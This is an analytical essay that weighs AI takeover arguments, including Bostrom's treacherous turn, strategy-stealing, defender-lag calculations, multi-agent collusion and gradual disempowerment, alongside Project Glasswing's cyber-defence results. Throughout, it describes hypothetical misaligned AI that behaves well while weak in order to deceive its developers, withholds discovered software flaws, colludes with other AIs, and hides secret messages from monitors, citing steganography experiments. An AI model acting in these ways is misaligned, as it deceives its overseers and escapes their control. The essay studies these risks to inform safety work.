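Even if AI soon does all the research, an intelligence explosion may not follow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two by dividing the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. METR's findings made him much more confident in the first step, since a moderate improvement in AI seems to have supplied a great deal of labour, but changed his view of the second only slightly.

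If extra labour has already made software research more than twice as fast, then $\sigma$ can't be as low as 0.5 with equal weights, because even unlimited labour would at most double the speed. But in all the other rows of the table, tenfold labour speeds up research by a factor of 2.3 to 3.2, and METR's estimate is too imprecise to show which of those rows is right. In one of them, full automation would make research four times as fast, with no further speed-up until more chips arrived, while in another there is no ceiling. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* similarly warns that it may be hard to detect an explosion in advance or to rule one out, and that what outsiders know depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

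## Takeover arguments: a new AI in an otherwise unchanged world

The best-known arguments that a misaligned AI could take over the world describe an AI far more capable than any today, but they often leave the rest of the world much as it is now. Even with rapid progress, an AI would have to overcome everyone who tried to stop it, and its chances would depend on what they could use against it.

### Six premises

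In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether the first AI to greatly outperform people at almost every intellectual task would have a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks this depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If it took days, rivals would have no time to catch up and governments no time to respond, but if it took decades, several projects could advance side by side. Bostrom also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak, so that people don't shut it down, and acts on its real goals only once it expects to win. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be little evidence that an AI is aligned.

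Yudkowsky's 2022 essay on artificial general intelligence, *AGI Ruin*, adds that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time people run an AI so capable that misalignment would kill everyone. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem in a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

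Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against a top chess program, which you can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat you. They also tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developer's control in a world much like today's. They offer it as an illustration, not a forecast.

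Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separate the reasons for thinking that AI systems might seek power from the reasons for thinking that they could get it. The takeover argument needs both, and a reconstruction of it has six premises:

1. Someone will build an AI far better than people at planning, persuasion and research.
2. Its goals will differ from the ones its designers intended.
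3. An AI with such goals would take control if it could.
4. Nobody will notice and correct the problem before the AI is ready to act.
5. When it acts, the rest of the world will have roughly today's technology and defences.
6. An AI that capable would defeat a world defended in that way.

The conclusion is that the AI takes control and keeps it. Premise 5 assumes a static environment. Authors seldom state this assumption, and usually imply it by describing an AI that improves while the defenders do not. Bostrom comes closest to defending it, since very little else can change if the AI improves within a few days. The chess comparison also depends on it, because the human is assumed to play unaided. Someone who could consult last year's chess program would still be the underdog against this year's, but might well get a draw.

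Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an argument for extinction must show why intervention and adaptation would fail, and that evidence for one step in a chain does not automatically support the rest. Strong evidence that AI systems have the wrong goals would therefore leave premise 5 as doubtful as before.

### The AIs that come first

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, rejects the scenario behind premise 5. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that before any AI can overpower everyone with advanced nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research. If an extraordinarily powerful misaligned AI suddenly appeared, the world would be in the position Yudkowsky describes, but Christiano thinks real development is very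 unlikely to go that way.

He has two main reasons. AI systems get better at research gradually, so they should be able to speed up alignment work well before they can improve themselves extremely quickly. They are also unlikely to hide their abilities until the last moment, because developers keep training them to do impressive things, and training selects against systems that hold back. An AI that could build a devastating technology would therefore come after others that had visibly done something slightly less impressive.

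Aligned systems could then reduce the danger without any single dramatic act. Christiano expects them to advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that misaligned AI is dangerous, and use up opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise have exploited to grow explosively.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. They can experiment on weaker systems, for example by studying how an AI might behave well in order to deceive its developers. He worries that nothing will force companies to do this work, because they can build valuable products without it.

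Christiano still thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He expects it to take years, perhaps months, for the world to go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable. In one of his two alternatives to Yudkowsky's story, less advanced AI systems kill people first. So a takeover could still happen without premise 5, but it might come earlier, from a weaker system, and against people who had some AI help of their own.

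Eric Drexler's *Incoherent AI scenarios are a threat* (2024) makes a similar complaint about scenarios in general. It objects to combining far-advanced AI with an otherwise unchanged world, and warns that such incoherence "could be lethal". The danger is that people prepare for a situation that can't arise and neglect the one that will. If AI can compress decades of weapons research into a year, for example, a coherent scenario also has to include what other people's AI systems did for software security and medicine in the meantime.

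In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of task-specific services instead of a single agent with its own goals. He still expects somebody to build a dangerous agent eventually. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he hopes that by then AI services will be able to detect a rogue agent, plan against it and develop weapons to fight it. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

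Advances in the rest of the world can help attackers as well as defenders. Forethought expects that a century of technological progress in a few years would bring new weapons of mass destruction as well as better ways to make decisions together. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* notes that Drexler says little about several questions, including how a highly capable world could go badly wrong. Drexler's complaint shows that premise 5 is unrealistic, but it leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more when the premise is dropped.

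### Stealing the AI's strategy

Christiano (2019) had earlier given a reason to expect people to be able to compete with advanced AI. *The strategy-stealing assumption* borrows an argument about games in which an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such method.

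Applied to AI, the assumption is that people with the help of aligned AI could do anything a misaligned AI with the same resources could do to gain influence over the long-term future. If people start with 99% of the world's resources, they should therefore end up with about 99% of the influence. They can copy the AI's way of gathering resources and decide later how to use them.

Christiano put the assumption forward partly to study how it could fail. Most obviously, people might not have aligned AI as capable as the misaligned AI. Even a small handicap adds up. Suppose a misaligned AI starts with 1% of all resources and doubles them every year. If safety precautions make people's resources grow 10% more slowly, the AI catches up in about 66 years. If people's resources double only every two years, it catches up in about 13.

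People may also be unable to copy some of an AI's strategies because they need to stay alive. Suppose people hold 99 units of resources and the AI holds 1. A war that destroys 95% of everything and leaves the rest to the AI would raise its holdings from 1 to 5. An AI that needs only machines and electricity might also gain from making the planet uninhabitable, which people could not. The AI could also threaten things people care about, and they may have nothing comparable to threaten.

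Finally, people may not try to secure long-term influence. Many care more about the next few years, and some may hand their resources to an AI that they wrongly trust. An aligned AI that defers to its users even when they are mistaken will also do worse than a rival that has no users to obey.

Strategy-stealing is therefore a weak guarantee of safety, but it does show that anyone making a takeover argument must identify something the misaligned AI can do that better-resourced people with their own AI cannot. This is easy in a static world, because people there have no such AI.

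### How far behind defenders can be

The takeover argument can do without an unchanged world. It needs only defences that are too far behind when the AI acts. Suppose an AI's capability doubles every $d$ months and defences in actual use reach any given level $L$ months after the AI does. The AI is then $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as the defences. If a takeover requires it to be at least $M$ times as capable, it can succeed only when

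$$L \ge d\,\log_2 M.$$

If defences don't improve, $L$ grows by one month every month, so it eventually exceeds any value of $M$. This is how premise 5 makes a takeover look inevitable. If defences keep improving at the same rate as the AI, $L$ stays constant, and a takeover may never become possible.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* gives figures that can be used for $d$. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. The table also includes a one-month doubling time for an intelligence explosion.

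| Doubling time of AI capability | Lag at which takeover becomes possible, $M = 10$ | The same, $M = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 4.7 months | 16 months | 31 months |
| 1 month | 3.3 months | 6.6 months |

A defender who takes a year to deploy new protections would be safe in the first two rows but not in the last. So the reply that defenders deploy slowly is much stronger when combined with a forecast of very fast progress. But defenders might also work faster with better AI, and then $L$ would shrink along with $d$.

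A sudden jump in capability has the same effect as a longer lag. When capability doubles every 4.7 months and a takeover requires a hundredfold advantage, defenders who are 12 months behind can fall another 19 months behind before a takeover becomes possible. A jump worth 20 months of ordinary progress would exceed that margin at once. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* predicts something like this, with steady improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence once AI systems learn to generate much better training data for themselves. On that view, it may be hard to stop at the kind of AI that defenders in Christiano's argument would rely on, which can do research on its own but is not yet far more competent than people.

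These numbers only illustrate the reasoning. Nobody knows the value of $M$, and no single number captures an AI's capability or a country's defences. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly compare AI capability with society's means of control, but warn against inferring too much from whether the gap is widening, since it may widen and still leave an adequate margin, or already be unsafe without widening.

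### One AI or several

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined what the "first critical try" means when other AI systems exist. He ties it to the first time that AI has a decisive strategic advantage, because from then on people's survival depends on what the AI chooses to do rather than what it can do. He distinguishes an AI that could take over alone from a group of AIs that could take over only by cooperating.

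Carlsmith thinks that by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each AI system, people may be able to prevent any single AI from ever gaining the power to defeat everyone else. There would then be no first critical try involving a single AI. This isn't possible in a static world, where a steadily improving AI must eventually gain that power.

But a world strong enough to resist one superhuman AI would probably depend on other powerful AIs to guard its computers and run its armed forces, and those AIs might be able to take over together. Carlsmith considers this situation harder to avoid, since it follows from relying on AI for protection. The first critical try would then be the first time people depended on these AIs not all choosing to take over. People could delay that try by relying less on AI for defence or by preventing the AIs from coordinating.

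If one AI could take over alone, its decision to try is enough to cause disaster. If a takeover requires five AIs and only one tries, people may survive. They could then examine the system that failed, warn others and retrain similar models, which is the sort of learning that Yudkowsky's argument excludes.

How much protection this gives depends on what counts as one AI. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as a single agent if they work towards the same outcomes. A million copies of one company's model, some doing research and others providing security, could therefore count as one AI capable of taking over by itself.

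A third reply to Christiano is strongest here. If all leading developers train their systems in similar ways, whatever made one system misaligned may also have affected the AIs defending against it, and better defences protect people only to the extent that those AIs are not rogue themselves. Christiano concedes that AI help with alignment doesn't make the problem go away, because people who can't solve it may not be able to trust AIs to solve it for them.

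Carlsmith also points out that there may be no clear moment when an AI becomes able to take over. Each new system might have better odds than the last, and people might not know when they had reached the first critical try. Getting through that try safely would not end the danger, because a more powerful system would bring another critical try.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them secure their own systems before any wider release. Premise 5 leaves out this kind of preparation, so the results are a useful test of that premise, at least for one type of defence.

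Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence was less clear on how much better it was at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but the programme included up to \$100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found only one minor flaw.

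Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, people would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and fix flaws rather than find them. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that notable organisations published about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the record before the model's announcement.

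Fixes came much more slowly. The figures below are from the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body), VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Flaws | Confirmed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May (Cloud Security Alliance) | Flaws disclosed to 281 open-source projects | 1,596 | 97 (6%) |
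| 8 September (VulnCheck) | All findings in Anthropic's public ledger | 26,153 | 202 (0.8%) |
| 2 November (VulnCheck) | All findings in Anthropic's public ledger | 37,966 | 217 (0.6%) |
| 30 November (EconoTimes) | Flaws in 680 open-source projects | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |

The ledger percentages probably make the response look slower than it was. Anthropic had made only about a fifth of the ledger's findings public by November, and it updates the ledger in infrequent batches. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. The first and last rows seem easier to compare. If they count the same kind of thing, the share of flaws fixed doubled in six months, but the number still waiting for a fix tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

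Many of the people who have to make the repairs are open-source maintainers with little time. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures, according to the company's May update as quoted on longform.social. Maintainers also have to sort real flaws from mistaken reports. By November, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and accepted six as minor flaws.

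Organisations that control their own code seem to have moved faster. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks said in effect that a year of security testing now took less than three weeks, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Defences therefore improved unevenly, and an attacker can look for those that fell behind. In the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *A Mythos moment?*, Pérez-Cruz says that such models strengthen both attack and defence but that the costs may favour attackers.

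Some of the alarm may still have been excessive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) rejects the claim that the model finds flaws better than other models do, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 flaws it traced to the company. Slow repairs had not led to a wave of attacks, at least by that measure.

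The head start may also have been short. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that by late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believed anyone could keep such capabilities out of hostile hands. That was less than three months after the programme began. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to deal with a serious flaw before its technical details become public.

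So premise 5 was false in this case, because defenders began to respond before the wider release. But much of the response had not yet reached the software people use, which supports the weaker premise that defences lag behind. The case can't show whether the lag would be long enough for a takeover. Defenders were mainly preparing for attacks by people using AI, and secure software would be only part of a defence against a superintelligence.

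Glasswing's partners also had to trust the model that was helping them. A misaligned model could report most of the flaws it found and withhold a few for later use. Partners could check for this by having other companies' models search the same code, which would work unless those models withheld the same flaws.

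## From one AI to many: whether numbers protect people

Glasswing's partners could guard against a dishonest model by having other companies' models check its work. Some people hope that such checks will protect the world more generally, because a dangerous AI would have to get past all the others. Unlike most takeover arguments, this reasoning doesn't assume a single agent. But many AIs together can also cause harm in ways that one AI cannot.

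### Services that check one another

Drexler gives a detailed version of the hopeful case, in which advanced AI is a collection of services. He expects developers to automate AI research one task at a time, so that the technology improves quickly without any single system improving itself. Together the services could match a superintelligent agent at every task, although none of them would have a goal for the whole world. For example, a translation system might need to understand chemistry, history and human motives to translate a book well, but it only turns one text into another. In a 2018 talk, Drexler accepted that many useful services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents, but he sees them as products of the technology rather than the source of its progress.

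A common objection is that superintelligent systems would collude against people instead of checking one another. Drexler replies that collusion is easy only under certain conditions. It is easier when the systems are few and similar, when they interact repeatedly and can see what the others do, and when the plan can succeed without all of them. Developers can arrange the opposite conditions by having many different systems propose answers and many others criticise them, telling each system only what its task requires, and giving it no memory of earlier tasks. A single honest critic could then expose a deception.

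A calculation, which is not Drexler's, shows how much this depends on the AIs being different. Suppose a harmful scheme needs all five of the AIs that guard something, and each has a 50% chance of joining. If they choose independently, the chance that all five join is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If they are copies of one model and always choose alike, the chance is 50%, the same as for a single AI.

The table adds a case between these two, with a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes all five choose alike. Otherwise they choose independently.

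| AIs the scheme needs | Independent AIs | 10% chance of a shared flaw | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3% | 8% | 50% |
| Any three | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Any one | 97% | 92% | 50% |

Adding more AIs protects little against a shared flaw. Twenty independent AIs would all join about once in a million cases, but with a 10% chance of a shared flaw, the chance that all of them join is at least 5% however many AIs there are.

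Variety makes things worse when one AI can do the damage alone, as the bottom row shows, even if each AI is fairly trustworthy. If each has only a 10% chance of attempting the harm, the chance that at least one of five independent AIs attempts it is 41%, compared with 10% for five copies of the same AI. Having many AIs therefore protects people only from harms that require several AIs or that other AIs can block. A bank creates this kind of protection when it requires two approvals for a large payment, but nobody has set up a similar safeguard for most of the things an AI could do on the internet.

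Real AIs may also be less varied than Drexler's argument requires. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect a small number of similar models to power many of the world's agents, because few companies can afford to train the best ones. Even models from different companies share much of their training data, and some learn from text that other models wrote. Very similar AIs might be able to collude without communicating, because each could reason that the others will probably make the same choice it does.

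Drexler responds to the related worry that AIs might infer that others like them exist and collude. He argues that an AI clever enough to make that inference would also infer that very different AIs exist, some of them built to catch it, and would see that collusion was risky. This is convincing if developers do build such AIs. His argument is also about question-answering systems whose information developers control. Agents that keep memories and meet repeatedly online are closer to the conditions he says make collusion easy.

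### Failures that no single AI causes

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, AIs with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, AIs with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, AIs cooperate when people want them to compete.

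To show miscoordination, researchers trained two versions of GPT-3.5 to choose actions for a car. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The two failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Either rule works if everyone follows it, so testing one model alone could easily miss the problem.

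Their example of conflict is an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents ran eight countries. All five language models tested escalated disputes to some degree, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available.

The example of collusion comes from the German petrol market, where stations began in 2017 to adopt software that sets prices using information such as past prices, competitors and the weather. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues think the programs had probably learned to collude, which can happen without anyone intending it. Similarly, two AIs that are supposed to criticise each other's work might learn that they do better by approving it.

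Miscoordination should become rarer as AIs get better at communicating, except perhaps when they must act in a split second. But Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable AIs could make conflict and collusion worse, since these come from the AIs' goals rather than a lack of skill.

Who can correct a failure depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. If one manufacturer's self-driving cars pull over to different sides, the manufacturer can retrain them. If the cars come from two manufacturers, the companies have to agree on a standard. On the open internet, there may be nobody to make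 such an agreement with.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Fishing shows why agents that each act sensibly can ruin something they share. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Each agent can take 10 tonnes a month forever. But if each takes 15 tonnes in one month, only 25 are left, which grow to 50. If they then go back to 10 tonnes each, they empty the lake.

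Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on problems of this kind in a benchmark called GovSim. Groups of agents had to manage a lake, a common pasture or industrial pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues note that when one agent starts to take too much, others often respond by taking more.

Vallinder and Hughes studied whether cooperation lasts when successful strategies spread. Their agents repeatedly chose between their own interest and the group's, and later generations could inherit the strategies that had worked best. Cooperation varied a good deal between models with similar abilities. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, while GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%.

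The most cooperative model is not necessarily the safest. Restraint that saves a fishery can also keep petrol prices high, and among AIs that guard one another it could mean that none reports the others. People need AIs that cooperate in some settings and refuse to in others, and neither of these experiments tests for that.

One way to prevent collusion is to read the messages AIs send each other. Motwani and colleagues asked one model to hide a secret in innocent-looking text, so that another model could recover it and an equally capable monitor would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%, while the older GPT-2 showed no ability. The models did better when they shared knowledge that the monitor lacked. These rates are low enough for monitoring to be useful, especially if some failed attempts alert the monitor, but they rose with the models' general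 ability.

Small errors can also build up as AIs pass information along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles several times in different styles and then answer factual questions about them. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and less than 60% after eight rewrites. Each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers on average, which an editor checking a single rewrite might accept.

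Deliberate attacks can spread much faster. Gu and colleagues showed that one manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents during ordinary exchanges. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of infected agents doubled at each step, for example, the attack would reach a million agents in 20 steps. The other agents do not check the infected one in this case, and a larger network mostly gives the attacker more agents to infect.

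The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's. The results show that such failures can occur, but not how often they would occur now. A newer model might be better at both managing the lake and hiding messages.

### Companies that run themselves

Competition between companies could produce an outcome that none of them wants, even if no AI disobeys anyone. Andrew Critch describes how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies that use software to do managers' jobs make decisions faster and the others fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and other industries then trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that can run without anything from outside.

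For a while people do well, because the web sells them goods very cheaply. That also makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do harm. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and board members are no longer sure whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies no longer need to please people. The companies gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

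Critch then changes the details, but the ending is always the same. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand better reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and the others follow or lose influence. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even though different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will usually catch up.

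In the story, competitive pressure to produce keeps the group going. Shutting down one company, or aligning its AI better, might only let another take its place. Critch recommends both giving AIs strong preferences against harming people and finding ways to reduce the pressure.

But a company whose AI works for its owners has no obvious reason to stop serving them. It could invest as cleverly as its rivals and still pay its owners enough to live well. Suppose a rival doubles in size ten times. Over the same period, a company that gives 1% of its growth to people doubles 9.9 times and ends up 93% as large, so giving hardly reduces its ability to compete.

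Letting people make the decisions could cost much more. If waiting for the board's approval makes a company grow 20% more slowly, it doubles eight times in the period its rival doubles ten times, and ends up a quarter as large. (These figures are illustrative and are not Critch's.) Each board might then tell its AI to stop asking for approval, even if every board would prefer that they all kept requiring it. In this example, competition removes people from the decisions but doesn't end the payments to them. However, people who no longer make the decisions may be unable to insist on the payments.

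Drexler expects leaders to keep the most important decisions because they won't want to give up their power, and because strategy unfolds slowly enough for them to choose among options that AI systems prepare. If keeping these decisions reduces a company's growth by 1% rather than 20%, the pressure in Critch's story is too weak to push people out. But AI could also speed up strategy itself, and a board may not have much control if none of its members understand the options they are choosing among.

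### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from companies to culture and government in *Position*, the conference version of their paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that these institutions serve people partly because people control them through deliberate choices, such as what to buy and whom to vote for, and partly because the institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. AI could remove that need without anyone deciding that it should.

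Each employer that replaces a worker with AI has an ordinary reason, which is that the AI is cheaper. As wages become a smaller share of income, workers account for a smaller share of spending, and companies have less reason to produce what workers want. More of the economy's output goes to whoever owns the machines, or to other automated companies.

Culture changes in a similar way. In the past, beliefs that stopped their followers from working or raising children had trouble lasting. If AIs can do the work and also produce the stories, arguments and companionship that people consume, ideas that are bad for people could keep spreading. Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* accept this part of its argument. The notes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* call it "a great point" that culture has so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive.

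The state may be the most important case, because people usually turn to it when a market fails them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger economies and armies, not because rulers became more moral.

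Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from people's work. If it neglects schools and hospitals so badly that people earn half as much, it loses 40% of its revenue. Now suppose that AI companies later pay 980 units and people's work brings in only 20. The same neglect would then cost the government 1% of its revenue. It could afford much better schools than before, but it would have lost most of its financial reason to provide them.

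Countries that live on oil money are the nearest existing comparison, and many of their governments answer little to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. Rich democracies also spend a great deal on retired people, whom they don't need as workers or soldiers. This suggests that votes and sympathy have some influence even when people aren't economically needed, although these countries still depend on their other citizens.

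Kulveit and colleagues think the three changes would reinforce one another. Rich AI companies could influence laws and public opinion, a changed culture could alter how people vote and what they buy, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would be reluctant to restrict them. People who tried to use one institution to correct another would find both less responsive. Humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI seized power or disobeyed its instructions.

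### Ownership and votes

The main objection is that people would still own the companies and have votes. Most shareholders today know little about what their companies do but still receive dividends. If AI systems follow their owners' instructions, automated companies should make their owners extremely rich. People without shares could vote to tax those who have them. A 1% tax on an economy a thousand times the size of today's would raise ten times today's output. If machines were using up the farmland and voters were starving, a politician who promised to stop this should win easily.

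On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power. That could be terrible for everyone else, but some people would still be in charge. For all of humanity to lose control, the owners would also have to lose control of what they own. The paper's critics ask how that would happen.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems. An AI that faithfully serves a company or ministry serves people only as well as that organisation does, which may be less well than it appears. Property and elections also need someone to uphold them. If courts, police and election offices depend on AI and no longer on the public, owners and voters still have legal rights but less means of enforcing them. Ownership would give people even less control if AIs could own property themselves, as some proposals for AI rights would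 allow.

The British monarchy shows that a legal power can outlast the ability to use it. The monarch can still refuse to approve an act of Parliament, but none has done so since 1708. The comparison also helps the critics, because English and French revolutionaries executed kings who would not give way, and later monarchs had good reason to be more accommodating. If people would surrender their power only after AIs had taken some countries by force, then gradual disempowerment depends on the kind of takeover it was supposed not to need.

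How quickly people notice an obviously bad change also matters, because owners and voters can reverse it if they act while institutions still respond to them. Critch's story and *Gradual Disempowerment* both describe harm that comes with cheap goods and rising wealth, so people may have little reason to object early on. But neither shows that everyone would miss the warning signs, including people who could ask an honest AI what was likely to happen.

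The argument for gradual disempowerment also makes a closed-world assumption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that it assumes AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Unemployed voters might demand limits on data centres, or unrest might disrupt the supply of chips. Allowing for interruptions weakens the argument, because they would give people time to respond while institutions still needed them. It doesn't refute it, since governments that depended on AI for revenue and defence would try hard to keep it running.

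Dropping the single-agent assumption weakens one argument for catastrophe but introduces another. A single AI is less likely to take over if it needs help from others that are truly different from it. But many AIs could leave people without power even if each one does as it is told. Measures against one danger can increase the other. For example, more independent developers would make AIs less alike and collusion harder, but they would also add to the competition that pushes people out of decisions.

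## Race arguments: fixed rules and no new agreements

Competition can also lead developers to take risks with the AI itself. A company that spends six months testing a system may lose the market to one that spends a month, so each has a reason to test less than it would without rivals. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem, assuming that the teams can't make agreements and that no government restrains them.

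### Two teams and one prize

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's $s$, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team.

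A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works. The number $e$ measures hostility. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety of 0.8, a team that cuts its safety to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. That is worth about 0.008, because winning is worth 0.8. The cut also makes disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs 0.005. So the team makes the cut, its rival does the same, and they go on until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. In general, this happens at

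$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. In the example $s$ is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has a 25% chance of building an AI that works, half of what it would have if both chose complete safety.

The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases. The last three columns show the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Hostility ($e$) | Range of skill ($\mu$) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
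|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Less hostility between teams reduces the risk, and so does a wider range of skill, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. More teams usually increase the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

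Information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose everyone knows that one team's capability is 0.7 and the other's is 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, its rival could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2. The leader can keep its lead only by cutting its safety level to 0.1, which makes disaster 90% likely. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell when a race is this close.

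### Other players and a shared prize

The teams, the prize and the rules never change in this model. Mergers would reduce the number of teams, and in the first column of results, the risk falls from 80% with five teams to 50% with two.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect when firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects the technology to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. An extra player can also help, since a cautious public project could encourage private firms to take more care. Mergers concentrate power, a harm that neither model includes.

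Sharing the prize has a larger effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* adds shared gains to the original model. In the two-team example, whose figures are not from that paper, if a successful winner gives the other team a quarter of the prize, both teams choose a safety of 0.75 and the risk falls from 50% to 25%. If the winner gives away a third, both choose complete safety. The winner still gets twice as much as the loser, but the difference is too small to justify the risk.

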